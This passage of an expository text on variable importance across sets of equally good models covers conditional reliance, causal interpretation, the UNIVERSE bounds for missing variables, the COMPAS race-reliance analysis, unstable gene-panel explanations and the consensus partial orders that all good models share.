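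Borgonovo and colleagues show the same failure for two variables that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Switching residuals kept most points close to the data but put some outside the 0-to-1 range. They instead convert each variable to a normal distribution using the ranks of its values, switch the residuals on that scale, and convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the original data if the converted variables are jointly normal.

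Otherwise the guarantee does not hold. If the points lie on a circle, for instance, the average of one coordinate does not depend on the other. Switching residuals is then the same as an ordinary shuffle, which puts points in the empty centre. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of method. For the zoning variable, this method gave 0.72, while an alternative that generates artificial copies of the variables gave 54.

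### The conditional range in data set B

In data set B, the correlation is 0.9, so X1 is the sum of 0.9·X2 and a remainder with a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If this remainder is independent of X2, as it is for normal variables, the conditional switch exchanges only the remainders.

For the best model, 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, the error after the switch is the noise plus half the difference between two independent remainders. That difference has a variance of 0.38, so half of it has a variance of 0.095. The noise adds 1, which makes the conditional switched loss 1.095. Conditional reliance is therefore about 1.10, compared with an ordinary reliance of 1.5.

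For any linear model in this example, the same calculation gives

conditional model reliance = 1 + 0.19·b1 ÷ loss

With a loss limit of 1.1, b1 can range from −0.23 to 1.23, and the loss is exactly 1.1 at both ends. The conditional range is therefore 0.96 to 1.21. As with the ordinary range, the lower end can be read as 1.

| Model | Loss | Reliance on X1 | Conditional reliance on X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
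| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.95·X2 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95·X1 | 1.05 | 2.72 | 1.17 |
| 1.21·X1 − 0.21·X2 | 1.10 | 3.49 | 1.21 |

For linear models with squared error, the γ search can also find the conditional range, because the loss after switching residuals is still a quadratic function of the coefficients. Fisher and colleagues developed their methods only for ordinary reliance and suggested that similar results might hold for the conditional version.

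### Two different questions

Ordinary and conditional reliance are different quantities, so the ordinary value should not be treated as a faulty estimate of the conditional one. The true relationship in data set B is linear everywhere, so the best model makes no extrapolation error. Its reliance still falls from 1.5 (ordinary) to 1.10 (conditional), entirely because of the change in definition.

Ordinary reliance measures how much worse a model would predict if the values of X1 became unrelated to everything else. This can happen, for example, when a sensor fails or someone merges the wrong column into a data set. Conditional reliance measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on information that only X1 provides.

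The distinction affects how to interpret some of the evidence against shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated a simulation from Hooker and colleagues with ten variables, each with a fixed coefficient, and gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. They treated conditional importance as the truth, so the correct importance of these two variables fell from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 with it. For a linear model and a neural network, shuffling gave the two variables about the same importance as it did without correlation. This is an error only if the aim is to measure conditional importance. For the random forest, however, shuffling gave them a higher importance than without correlation, which is harder to defend whether or not the aim is to measure conditional importance.

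Conditional reliance is closely related to the rise in loss from refitting without the variable. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* proves that, for linear models fitted by least squares, the conditional rise in loss is about twice the rise from refitting. In data set B, the two rises are 0.095 and 0.0475. In the paper's simulations, the two approaches also ranked the variables in the same order for random forests, neural networks and linear models.

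The choice between these methods can change which variables an analyst keeps. In the paper, a random forest predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked high by ordinary shuffling but low when the forest was retrained with the temperature column shuffled. An analyst who selected variables by the first ranking might have kept temperature and left out the year, which could have made later predictions worse.

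But conditional reliance cannot show whether a model uses a variable, which matters if the variable is race and others can serve as proxies for it. The model 0.95·X1 uses only X1, yet its conditional reliance on X1 is just 1.17. If X1 were an exact copy of X2, the value would be 1 for every model. Conditional reliance can also make two variables look unimportant when the information they share is essential. In data set B, both have a conditional range that ends at 1.21, although a model without either has a loss of 1.95. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* recommends removing or shuffling such pairs together and then refitting the model.

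### Reliance and treatment effects

Even a conditional range describes only how much models rely on a variable, while many readers want to know whether changing the variable would change the outcome. Fisher and colleagues' Proposition 19 connects reliance to causal effect for one model, the true conditional mean, which gives the actual average outcome for every combination of the inputs.

The proposition applies to squared error and a yes-or-no treatment T, such as whether a patient received a drug. The other inputs, C, are characteristics of the patient before treatment. Every patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the treatment effect is the difference between them. Two assumptions are necessary:

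- Conditional ignorability: among patients with the same C, who receives the drug is unrelated to their potential outcomes.
- Positivity: for every value of C, some patients receive the drug and some do not.

Under these assumptions, the reliance of the true conditional mean on the treatment is

MR = 1 + Var(T) ÷ V × (S1 + S0)

V is the average variance in the outcome that T and C leave unexplained. S1 is the square of the average treatment effect among treated patients, plus the variance of that effect across treated patients with different values of C. S0 is the same quantity among untreated patients.

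Suppose half the patients receive a drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points in everyone who takes it, and the unexplained variance is 100. Var(T) is 0.25, and S1 and S0 are both 100, so reliance is 1 + 0.25 × 200 ÷ 100 = 1.5. If the drug instead lowers blood pressure by 10 points in one half of the patient population and raises it by 10 in the other, and C identifies the two groups, the average effect is zero. The variance of the effect is 100, however, so reliance is again 1.5. If only a tenth of patients receive the original drug, Var(T) falls to 0.09 and reliance to 1.18, although the drug's effect is the same.

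Reliance on the treatment depends on how large the treatment's effect is, how much that effect varies between patients, how common the treatment is and how noisy the outcome is. It does not show whether the treatment helps or harms.

Positivity also resolves the extrapolation objection in this setting. If doctors never give the drug to children, switching treatments creates treated children, for whom the data contain no outcomes. Positivity rules this out by requiring that every kind of patient could receive either treatment.

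### Why a range is not a causal estimate

The proposition concerns the true conditional mean, which is unknown. The model class may not include it, and may contain no good model that relies on the treatment to the same degree, as sometimes happened in the earlier bootstrap simulation.

Even if the range contains the true conditional mean's reliance on the variable, the causal reading requires ignorability. The data cannot confirm this assumption, and a model can predict well even when it is false.

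Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and stay 20 days on average, while the others are mildly ill and stay 10. The variance within each group is 25. A drug has no effect on the length of stay, but doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. An analyst without data on severity sees that treated patients stay 19 days on average and untreated patients 11. The best model predicts these two averages, with a loss of 34 and a reliance on the drug of 1.94. The best model without the drug has a loss of 50, so with a tolerance of 10% every good model relies on the drug.

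The lower end is correctly above 1, because predicting well from the available data requires knowing who received the drug. But the drug has no effect, and if the analyst had recorded severity, the true conditional mean would not have depended on the drug.

### When an important variable is missing

A similar change occurs in real credit data. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) computed ranges of variable importance for predicting loan default as they added variables to the data. Importance here is a difference, so zero means no importance. When the share of accounts with an outstanding balance was the only variable, its range lay above zero. After they added other variables, the range included zero.

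The UNIVERSE method bounds how important a variable would be in the true conditional mean if the analyst had measured everything relevant. It does this by fixing the missing variable at one value. In the hospital example, fixing severity splits the true conditional mean into two sub-models. One predicts 20 days for everyone, as if all patients were severe cases, and the other predicts 10. Neither depends on severity, so both use only the data the analyst has.

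The analyst doesn't know these sub-models, but can look for a set of models that must contain them, given an upper limit, ε_unobs, on the loss of every sub-model when applied to the whole population. If the sub-models belong to the model class, they are all in the Rashomon set with that limit. Here ε_unobs limits a model's loss itself, not how far that loss exceeds a reference model's.

In the hospital example, each sub-model is right on average for half the patients and wrong by 10 days for the other half, so its loss is 25 + 50 = 75. A loss limit of 75 admits both sub-models. Neither uses the drug, so the range of the drug's importance correctly includes zero. But this limit is more than twice the best model's loss of 34. If an important variable is missing, the limit may have to be so high that the range excludes very little.

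The analyst cannot determine ε_unobs from the data, so they have to justify it from knowledge of the subject. Choosing a low value means assuming that the measured variables already contain most of the relevant information.

### The correction for different groups

A set that contains all the sub-models is still not enough, because each one's importance should be measured only in its own group, and the analyst can't tell who belongs to which group. The paper illustrates this with an example in which X1, X2 and a hidden variable U are independent coin flips. If U is 0, the outcome equals X1. If U is 1, the outcome is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and 0 otherwise.

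With U known, prediction is perfect, and switching X1 makes it wrong half the time, so the true importance of X1 is 0.5. Without U, each sub-model is wrong for a quarter of the population before the switch and for half of it afterwards, so the importance of X1 is 0.25. The best possible loss without U is also 0.25, and X1 has the same importance in every model that attains it. The range of X1's importance over the best models is therefore the single value 0.25, half the true importance.

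UNIVERSE widens the range by τ, a second number that the analyst supplies. This number is the largest possible difference between a sub-model's importance in its own group and its importance in the rest of the population. In the example, τ is 0.5, and the widened range of −0.25 to 0.75 contains the true value.

The full guarantee also corrects for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ − γ, the true importance lies between

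lowest importance − τ − α and highest importance + τ + α

where the lowest and highest values come from all models with a penalised sample loss of at most

ε_unobs + ε_n + λ

As in the outer bound of Fisher and colleagues, the margin α allows for errors in the estimated importance, and ε_n for errors about which models are good. They fail with probability at most γ and δ. For a loss between 0 and 1,

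ε_n = √(ln(C/δ) ÷ 2n)

where C is at least the number of good models in the population. With 10,000 observations, a million good models and δ = 0.1, this is 0.028. The last term, λ, is the largest penalty that any model can receive for its size. Without this term, the penalty could exclude a sub-model that predicts well enough.

### Tests with a hidden variable

Nobody knows the true importance of a variable in real data, so Donnelly and colleagues kept the inputs of four real data sets and replaced the outcomes. The data sets covered criminal reoffending, student dropout, loan repayment and wine quality. They split each data set in half and fitted a decision tree to each half, without letting the second tree use any variable the first had used. Each tree's predictions became the outcomes for its half. The hidden variable was which half an observation came from.

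Samples ranged from 100 to 500,000 observations, with 100 samples drawn at each size. The intervals were meant to contain the true importance at least 80% of the time. They did so on all four data sets, but only with all three corrections, which account for missing models, errors in estimating importance and differences between groups. Leaving out the margin α was especially harmful in a related test that required intervals to cover the importance of every sub-model. Without α, intervals from samples of more than 10,000 observations never did.

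These tests support the theorems, but they used the correct values of ε_unobs and τ, which an analyst would have to guess. If the guesses are too low, the guarantee fails, and if they are too high, the intervals may be too wide to be useful.

### Could a bank replace a risk score?

Donnelly and colleagues suggest asking how large ε_unobs would have to be to change a conclusion, rather than guessing a single value for it. They apply this to the external risk score in the credit data that FICO released. Banks often pay for this score, and every nearly optimal sparse decision tree relies on it. But the data lack variables such as income, which might contain the same information.

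The best tree has an error rate of 29%. If τ is zero, the lower bound on the score's importance reaches zero once ε_unobs is 0.32, an error rate of 32%. If τ is larger, a smaller ε_unobs is enough. They conclude that the score's importance is not robust to moderate amounts of missing information, and that other, more interpretable variables could easily replace it.

The bound supports the first conclusion but not the second. A lower bound of zero means that the method cannot rule out a replacement, but it does not show that one exists. The study did not test income or any other new variable. The corrections for sampling error also lower the bound, so the result may be partly due to limited data.

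A different model class provides better evidence that a lender could do without the score. The two-layer additive risk model in the earlier comparison hardly relied on the score and was more accurate than the best sparse tree. It used the variables already in the data, so the apparent need for the score may come from restricting the class to small trees as much as from missing variables.

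## The COMPAS study: bounding what a secret model relies on

In their main application, Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Courts and other agencies across the United States use it, for example when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, which became part of Equivant in 2017, has kept the exact formula secret, so the researchers could not inspect the model.

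### COMPAS and the dispute over race

COMPAS produces one score for the risk of any new offence and another for the risk of a violent one. Both run from 1 to 10, and equivant, the company behind COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but according to the company's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk model.

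In Wisconsin, a defendant named Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in sentencing. A Stanford CIS article summarises the argument that it was unfair to rely on a score whose accuracy the defence could not assess or challenge. The state's supreme court rejected the claim in 2016, stressing that the score was only advisory. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote Brandon Garrett's reply that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

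The same year, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Reporters obtained the defendants' scores through a public records request and matched them with court records. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score for general reoffending. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

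ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression to the violence score. Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score, after adjustment for sex, age group, prior offences, the current charge and later violent offending.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal on the federal courts' website, concluded that the article was based on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. By another measure, the score treated the two groups similarly, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high general score later reoffended.

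The error rates measure how well the score predicts reoffending in each group. The regression concerns what determines the score, which is the only one of these questions Fisher and colleagues address.

### Models that imitate a score

The models in the study predict each person's COMPAS violence score, not whether they reoffended. A good model therefore comes close to that score, even if the score was a poor forecast.

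Fisher and colleagues used the Broward County records of 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian, and left out other groups because they were too small. They labelled age, the number of prior offences and whether the current charge is a felony "admissible", and race and sex "inadmissible". They did not mean these labels to be legally precise. COMPAS does not use race directly, but it could use proxies, which are variables statistically related to race.

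The model class consists of kernel models, which predict a person's score from their similarity to 500 defendants in the training set. Those 500 defendants were also used to set the reference model, the cap on the weights and the tolerance, which was 10% of the cross-validated squared error. The other 2,873 defendants were used to measure reliance and compute the ranges.

### The two ranges

| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
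|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Algorithm reliance | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Refitting without race and sex lowered the error on the held-out defendants by 6%, so these variables did not help the fitted model. Other good models may rely on race and sex more than the reference model does, but switching the two variables raises a good model's loss by at most 56%.

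The two sample ranges do not overlap, so every good model relies more on the admissible variables than on race and sex. The bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, between 1.62 and 1.73, so this ordering is a little less certain for the population.

The paper misstates one of its bounds. For race and sex, it correctly uses the end of the bootstrap interval, stating that if COMPAS relied on them by a factor above 1.73, a result as low as the observed one would have a probability below 5%. For the other variables, the corresponding statement uses 1.77, the lower end of the sample range, but the bootstrap interval gives 1.62.

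Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a "modest" one. In a later rerun by Smith and colleagues, the reference model had a squared error of 2.86, or a typical miss of 1.7 points on the ten-point scale. At the reliances in the table, switching race and sex would raise the typical miss to 1.8 points, and switching the other three variables would raise it to 2.8.

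The upper end of the range allows a larger effect. Suppose a model's predictions differ by a fixed gap between two equally large groups, and the gap is the right size. Reliance is then 1 + gap² ÷ (2 × loss), by the formula for a yes-or-no variable in the previous section. For a model at the loss limit of 3.17, a reliance of 1.56 corresponds to a gap of 1.9 points, which is enough to move a defendant from a score of 3 or 4 into the medium band.

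### From the good models to COMPAS

The ranges describe kernel models that imitate COMPAS. To draw conclusions about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. They assume the same for the admissible variables. These assumptions are weaker than assuming that COMPAS belongs to the class, but they can't be tested with the data.

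It is unclear how to define reliance for COMPAS itself. Apart from errors in the records, COMPAS reproduces its own score exactly, so its loss is zero and the reliance ratio is undefined. A workable substitute is the average COMPAS score among people with the same five measured characteristics. This average can depend on race even if COMPAS uses only proxies for it, but it may understate how much COMPAS relies on those proxies.

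Suppose a score equals twice an employment measure plus other factors. The measure has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with race, and the other factors have a variance of 3 and are unrelated to either. A model that predicts the score from the employment measure has a loss of 3 and a reliance on it of 3.67. An auditor with data only on race can achieve a loss of 6 at best. Among the auditor's models with a loss within 10% of that, the highest reliance on race is 1.54. The auditor would report a modest role for race and its proxies, although the score depends heavily on one proxy, the employment measure.

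The upper end of the range for the admissible variables, 3.61, is set by the cap on the weights. No model in the class relies on these variables more, however well or poorly it predicts. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that COMPAS may therefore rely on them more than the range suggests. A looser cap might also raise the upper end for race and sex, which is 1.56.

### Why low reliance does not establish fairness

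The number of prior offences counts as admissible, but it can also be a proxy for race. Fisher and colleagues point to disproportionate arrest rates, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences, which can give two people with similar behaviour different records. Switching race and sex leaves those records unchanged, so a model that used priors purely as a substitute for race would have a reliance of 1 on race, meaning none. Its use of priors would count as reliance on the admissible variables.

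The paper relates the study to conditional statistical parity, a fairness criterion. A decision rule meets it if, among people with the same legitimate characteristics, decisions are independent of the sensitive variable. The criterion becomes weaker as the analyst accepts more proxies for the sensitive variable as legitimate.

Low reliance on race also does not imply equal error rates. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, report that a model based only on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. That model ignores race, but its error rates can still differ between racial groups because the groups differ in their distributions of age and reoffending.

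### The same data with random forests

In 2020, Smith, Mansilla and Goulding repeated the analysis with their method for random forests, using the same data and the same split into training and test cases. They report in their *Supplementary Material* that they first reran the kernel analysis exactly and confirmed the published results for the two groups of variables. They then computed ranges for each variable separately, this time on the training data.

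The forest used as the reference model had a squared error of 2.73 on the test cases, slightly lower than the kernel model's 2.86. With the setting of 3.17, the two model classes gave similar ranges, and both contained models that predicted well without relying on race. This makes it less likely that the finding on race is specific to kernel models. The comparison does not test the assumption about unmeasured proxies, because both analyses used the same five variables.

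In the forests, age's range was much wider at a tolerance of 3.17 than at zero. Smith and colleagues conclude that age shares information with other variables, which a model might use instead of age.

This finding needs some caution because the paper calls 3.17 the tolerance. In the kernel analysis, 3.17 has to be the loss limit, which is the reference model's 2.86 plus a tolerance of about 0.31. A tolerance of 3.17 would have allowed errors of up to 6.03. Refitting without age, priors and the felony charge gives an error of about 5.35 (1.87 × 2.86), so a good model could have omitted all three, and the lower end of their reliance range could hardly have been 1.77.

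For the forests, however, the paper's other setting was zero, which makes sense only as a tolerance. If the forest program also treated 3.17 as a tolerance, it allowed errors of up to 5.90, so the wide range for age may be partly due to inaccurate forests.

The refitting results in the supplement suggest that age is hard to replace. Refitting without age multiplied the loss by 1.66, which would raise the forest's error to about 4.5, well above a limit of 3.17. Refitting without the number of priors multiplied the loss by only 1.074, which would keep either reference model within the limit. A model can therefore approximate the violence score quite well without the number of priors, though the refitted model could still use race and the other variables.

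### Reconstructing part of the formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of COMPAS itself from the raw scores, which the company converts to the ten-point scale. The company's guide for practitioners describes the raw violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and education and work. The two age variables lower the score and the others raise it.

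If the terms add up, people with no arrests or other criminal history before the current arrest should have the lowest scores for their age, provided their other answers also add nothing. The lower edge of a plot of score against age then shows the contribution of age alone. The observed edge was curved, although the guide's formula implies a straight one. On the fitted edge, the violence score falls by 0.205 per year of age up to about 22, by 0.070 up to about 35, by 0.040 up to about 48, and by 0.026 after that.

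ProPublica's regression divided age into under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. On the fitted curve, the score falls by about 1.1 between 25 and 45, but the regression treats everyone in that group as the same age. If black defendants tend to be younger than other defendants in the same group, the regression can attribute part of the effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve and predicted the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of four kinds of model by only 2 to 3%, for example from 0.460 to 0.447 for random forests. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

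This agrees with the low range for race and sex but does not independently confirm it, because both analyses use Broward County data and lack the answers on education and work, which are part of the violence score. Rudin and colleagues object to earlier attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's limited variables, because a measured variable can pick up the effect of a correlated one that is missing. The same objection applies to the kernel models unless the assumption about proxies holds. Subtracting the age curve avoids this problem for age if the assumptions behind the curve are correct, but the comparison with and without race still has it.

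They also found that COMPAS depended surprisingly little on criminal history, and worried that it might instead depend heavily on questions related to poverty, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the formula in the guide was an informal description that left out transformations of the variables, which is compatible with a curved age effect. They also objected that the reconstruction had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis of the general score with arrests, the lower edge for criminal history was somewhat clearer. They accepted that cleaner records might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history, so the score's apparently weak dependence on it may be partly due to the data.

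## What the ranges mean for explanations

Fisher and colleagues studied models that imitate COMPAS because they could not inspect COMPAS itself. Most analysts can inspect their own model and report which variables it relies on. The argument for also computing a range is that this report may reflect the analyst's choices. If a different penalty or random starting value would have produced an equally accurate model with a different explanation, the explanation depends partly on that choice. Properties shared by all good models don't depend on it, so they are better evidence about the prediction problem.

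### A tuning choice that changes the reported genes

Medical researchers often train a model to tell tumours from normal tissue, then report the genes it relies on most as a biological finding. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) tested how much such a list depends on the strength of the penalty on large coefficients.

Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to the activity of 1,000 genes in tumour and normal samples, splitting the patients into training and test groups in 100 ways and trying 100 penalties on each split. All models within a split used the same patients, so any difference between them came from the penalty.

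On average, the models classified 98.4% of the test samples correctly, and the averages for strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points. The study compared the models' explanations using two common methods for explaining individual predictions, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes random changes to a case and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the variables. LIME ranked the gene HMGCS2 among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

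Researchers often try several penalties and average the explanations. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each did this twice on the same data, once with ten penalties centred on a strong value and once with ten centred on a weak one. The average accuracies differed by 0.06 points. Each researcher then picked the top ten genes from each average for laboratory work. The two selections shared 6.8 genes on average, but only 2.4 if the researcher first excluded 25 genes that ranked high under both strong and weak penalties.

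Averaging can also produce an explanation that fits none of the models averaged. When the ten penalties included both strong and weak values, 43 of the 50 averaged lists combined the genes typical of strong penalties with those typical of weak ones more fully than any single model in the average did.

The phrase "same accuracy" needs some qualification, because these models make so few errors that a small gap in accuracy is a large relative difference in errors. The weakly penalised models are 0.21 points less accurate than the strongly penalised ones, so they make about 14% more errors. A typical weakly penalised model would narrowly fail to count as good if the reference were a strongly penalised model and the tolerance were the 10% that Fisher and colleagues use. The comparison between the simulated researchers is more convincing, because the gap of 0.06 points is only about 4% of the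 errors.

In another experiment, the study reconstructed a published search for biomarkers and refitted the model on 20 resamples of the patients. The standard procedure would have produced a list of 50 genes. The refitted model closest to that list had 23 of the 50 among its top genes, and no gene on the list was a top gene in all 20 models.

### Networks that differ only by chance

Analysts choose a penalty deliberately, but few think about the choices that Apicella and colleagues examined in the experiment mentioned earlier, which used groups of 100 neural networks. The experiment covered three tabular data sets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two image data sets. When two good networks assigned the same example to the same class, the researchers measured how many of the most important variables the two explanations shared. They repeated this with four explanation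 methods and with cut-offs from the top 5% to the top 25% of variables.

On the tabular data, networks with different starting values generally agreed least, though differences in accuracy did little to reveal this. On the spoken letters, average accuracy was about 86% whichever source of randomness varied. On the images, it mattered less which source varied. The experiment cannot show why, because the image networks also had a different design.

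The good networks also sometimes predicted different classes for the same photograph. In one of the image sets, this happened for up to half of the photographs. This measure counts a photograph even if only one network differs from the rest, so most of the networks may still have agreed on it.

### When different explanations do not mean different mechanisms

Some of the disagreement between explanations of two networks can come from the explanation method, so Apicella and colleagues warn that low agreement is not conclusive evidence that the networks work differently.

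In the gene study, two weakly penalised models shared an average of 62% of their top 50 genes according to LIME and 95% according to SHAP, for the same population of models. LIME adds random variation of its own, whereas SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression, so much of the disagreement under LIME probably did not come from the models.

Two models may also use different genes that reflect the same biological process. Bensmail tested whether the top genes of strongly and weakly penalised models belonged to different known pathways. Only one of 200 gene lists produced a significant result. The test could detect a group of 30 related genes but missed a group of eight, so it does not rule out small differences. Bensmail therefore does not claim that the models represent different biological programmes.

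Neither study measured model reliance, but both support the premise that an explanation can change with a choice that hardly affects accuracy.

### What an explanation is about

Whether a range helps depends on what the explanation is meant to describe: a deployed model, the whole set of models that predict well, or the process that produced the data.

For a deployed model, the relevant quantity is its own reliance on each variable. In Rudin and colleagues' 2024 credit comparison, for example, the logistic regression relied mainly on the share of the credit limit in use. If a lender uses this model, the existence of an equally accurate model that ignores the variable doesn't change how the lender decided an application. A range is useful here mainly when outsiders can't inspect the model, as with COMPAS. Using it then requires assuming that some good model relies on the variable as much as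 the secret one does. Even a model's own reliance is an average over many people, so it doesn't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

A range is direct evidence about the good models as a group. Suppose a regulator asks whether the lender needs a contested variable. Even if the deployed model relies heavily on the variable, that doesn't show that the variable is necessary, because another model might predict well without it. If the lower end of the range is 1, some model in the class does predict well without it, and the lender cannot defend the variable by saying that accurate prediction requires it.

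A range is much weaker evidence about the process that produced the data. With squared error, no model has a lower expected loss than the true conditional mean, so if the model class contains the conditional mean, the population range must include that model's reliance on the variable. But an analyst rarely knows whether the class contains it, and a causal interpretation also requires the assumptions described earlier.

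Dong and Rudin describe a hypothetical case in which people who have offended before are more likely to reoffend, whatever their race, but discrimination makes black offenders more likely to be found guilty. A model that has only the official record could then predict better by using race. A clean record would be stronger evidence that a black person had not offended, since an offence would have been more likely to lead to a conviction. Good models might therefore rely on race even though race had no influence on reoffending.

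### All variables at once

As noted earlier, separate ranges do not combine into a description of one model. Five good models from data set B, with a tolerance of 0.1, show how reliance on X1 and reliance on X2 vary together:

| Model | Loss | Reliance on X1 | Reliance on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21·X1 − 0.21·X2 | 1.10 | 3.49 | 1.05 |
| 0.8·X1 + 0.2·X2 | 1.02 | 2.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
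| 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 2.21 |
| −0.21·X1 + 1.21·X2 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 3.49 |

As reliance on one variable rises from 1.5, reliance on the other falls. No good model has a reliance noticeably above 1.5 on both.

Dong and Rudin show such patterns with a variable importance cloud. Each good model is a point in the cloud, and each coordinate of the point is the model's reliance on one variable. In data set B, the cloud is a curved band that runs through the five models in the table. Dong and Rudin prove that the cloud is an ellipsoid aligned with the axes for linear models with uncorrelated variables and reliance defined as a difference. In data set A, the cloud is a circle.

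The whole cloud can't be drawn for more than three variables, so it is plotted two variables at a time. Six variables need 15 such diagrams. An experiment with 61 variables extracted from images of cats and dogs would have needed 1,830, so only the four most important variables were plotted. The 417 sampled models were then sorted into four groups, and one model from each group was compared.

For logistic regression, they find the good models by sampling:

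1. Fit the model with the lowest loss.
2. Draw 500 random sets of coefficients around it and discard those whose loss is too high.
3. Fit an ellipsoid to the remaining ones, enlarge it slightly, draw 500 new sets from it, and again discard those with too high a loss.
4. Repeat the third step until the ellipsoid stops changing.

As with any sampling method, the extreme values in the resulting cloud are only inner bounds, so the true range may be wider. The density of the points also means little, because the method is designed to sample more heavily near the edge of the set of models.

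In the Florida data on reoffending, reliance among the good logistic regressions went up to about 1.13 for having a prior offence and about 1.05 for race. In the diagram for these two variables, the edge with the highest reliance on priors slopes slightly, so among the models on that edge, which all have the same loss, those that rely less on priors rely more on race. The corresponding edge for priors and age is vertical, so a model can rely less on priors without relying more on age. Decision trees showed a similar trade-off between priors and race.

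Dong and Rudin conclude that race tends to be important only when prior history is not. This is too strong for the logistic regressions. In the models that rely most on race, with a reliance of about 1.05, reliance on prior history is still between 1.025 and 1.075. The diagram supports the weaker claim that the two variables can partly replace each other.

### Orderings that every good model shares

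A cloud may hold too much information for a reader who only wants to know which variables matter more than others. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) reports only the statements that hold for all good models. It explains individual predictions using SHAP or a similar method based on gradients, which measure how quickly the prediction changes with each input.

One example uses five neural networks trained on artificial data with four variables. Their typical errors were between 0.47 and 0.62, while the outcome had a standard deviation of 4.91. X1 and X2 have identical roles in the formula that generated the data. For one input where both had the same value, X2 was more important in four networks and X1 was more important in the other. Averaging the networks gave X2 a contribution of 4.65 and X1 a contribution of 3.90, although the network that ranked X1 higher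 was the second most accurate of the five.

The consensus rule does not order X1 and X2 relative to each other. It ranks both above X3 because both matter more than X3 in all five networks. It leaves out X4, which has no influence on the outcome, because X4's contribution is positive in some networks and negative in others. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of variables are not comparable.

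In practice the rule has to cover every good model, not just five. For linear and additive models with squared error, checking this is a simple optimisation problem. To test whether X1 always contributes more than X2, the program finds the minimum of X1's contribution minus X2's over all good models. If that minimum is above zero, X1 contributes more than X2 in every good model.

Two variables' ranges can overlap even when one variable contributes more than the other in every good model, so comparing the ranges is not enough. Suppose X1 is 2 and X2 is 1 in data set A, with a tolerance of 0.04. Among the good models, the contribution of X1 runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and that of X2 from 0.3 to 0.7. These ranges overlap, but the difference is between 0.05 and 0.95 in every good model, so X1 always contributes more. At a tolerance of 0.1, the difference can fall to −0.21, so the good models no longer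 all agree. Laberge and colleagues therefore plot how many statements all good models agree on at each tolerance, and look for a tolerance at which a small increase would not remove many more. This makes the remaining statements more robust, but it does not show that the chosen loss of accuracy is acceptable for the task.

One test of the method used the prices of 1,446 houses and additive models of 15 variables. For the third most expensive house, the top rating for overall quality contributed most to the high prediction in all good models. The order of ground-floor area, upper-floor area and garage size varied between those models, so the explanation could not rank them. For the cheapest house, the missing garage helped explain the low price in the best model but not in some other good models, so the explanation left it out.

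Models can agree and still be wrong. The good models all predicted between 350,000 and 415,000 dollars for the third most expensive house, which sold for 466,000. The partial order explains why they all predicted a high price but not why the house sold for even more. Laberge and colleagues had also removed strongly correlated variables beforehand, because they expected these to cause disagreement. On the full data, the models might have agreed on fewer statements.

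They also compared two people in the COMPAS data, using kernel models of the score for general reoffending. One was a 22-year-old black man with no prior offences and a score of 6, and the other was a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences and a score of 3. Race contributed to the gap between their scores in the best model, but had the opposite effect in other models with a loss at most 2% higher. Age was the largest contributor in all of them. This agrees with the low range for race and sex in the previous section and has the same weakness, because the models had only seven variables and COMPAS may use others.

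For random forests, the method considers only some of the good models. Laberge and colleagues call this conservative because every forest they include is accurate enough. But it makes a consensus rule less conservative, since a forest they left out could contradict a statement on which all the included forests agree.

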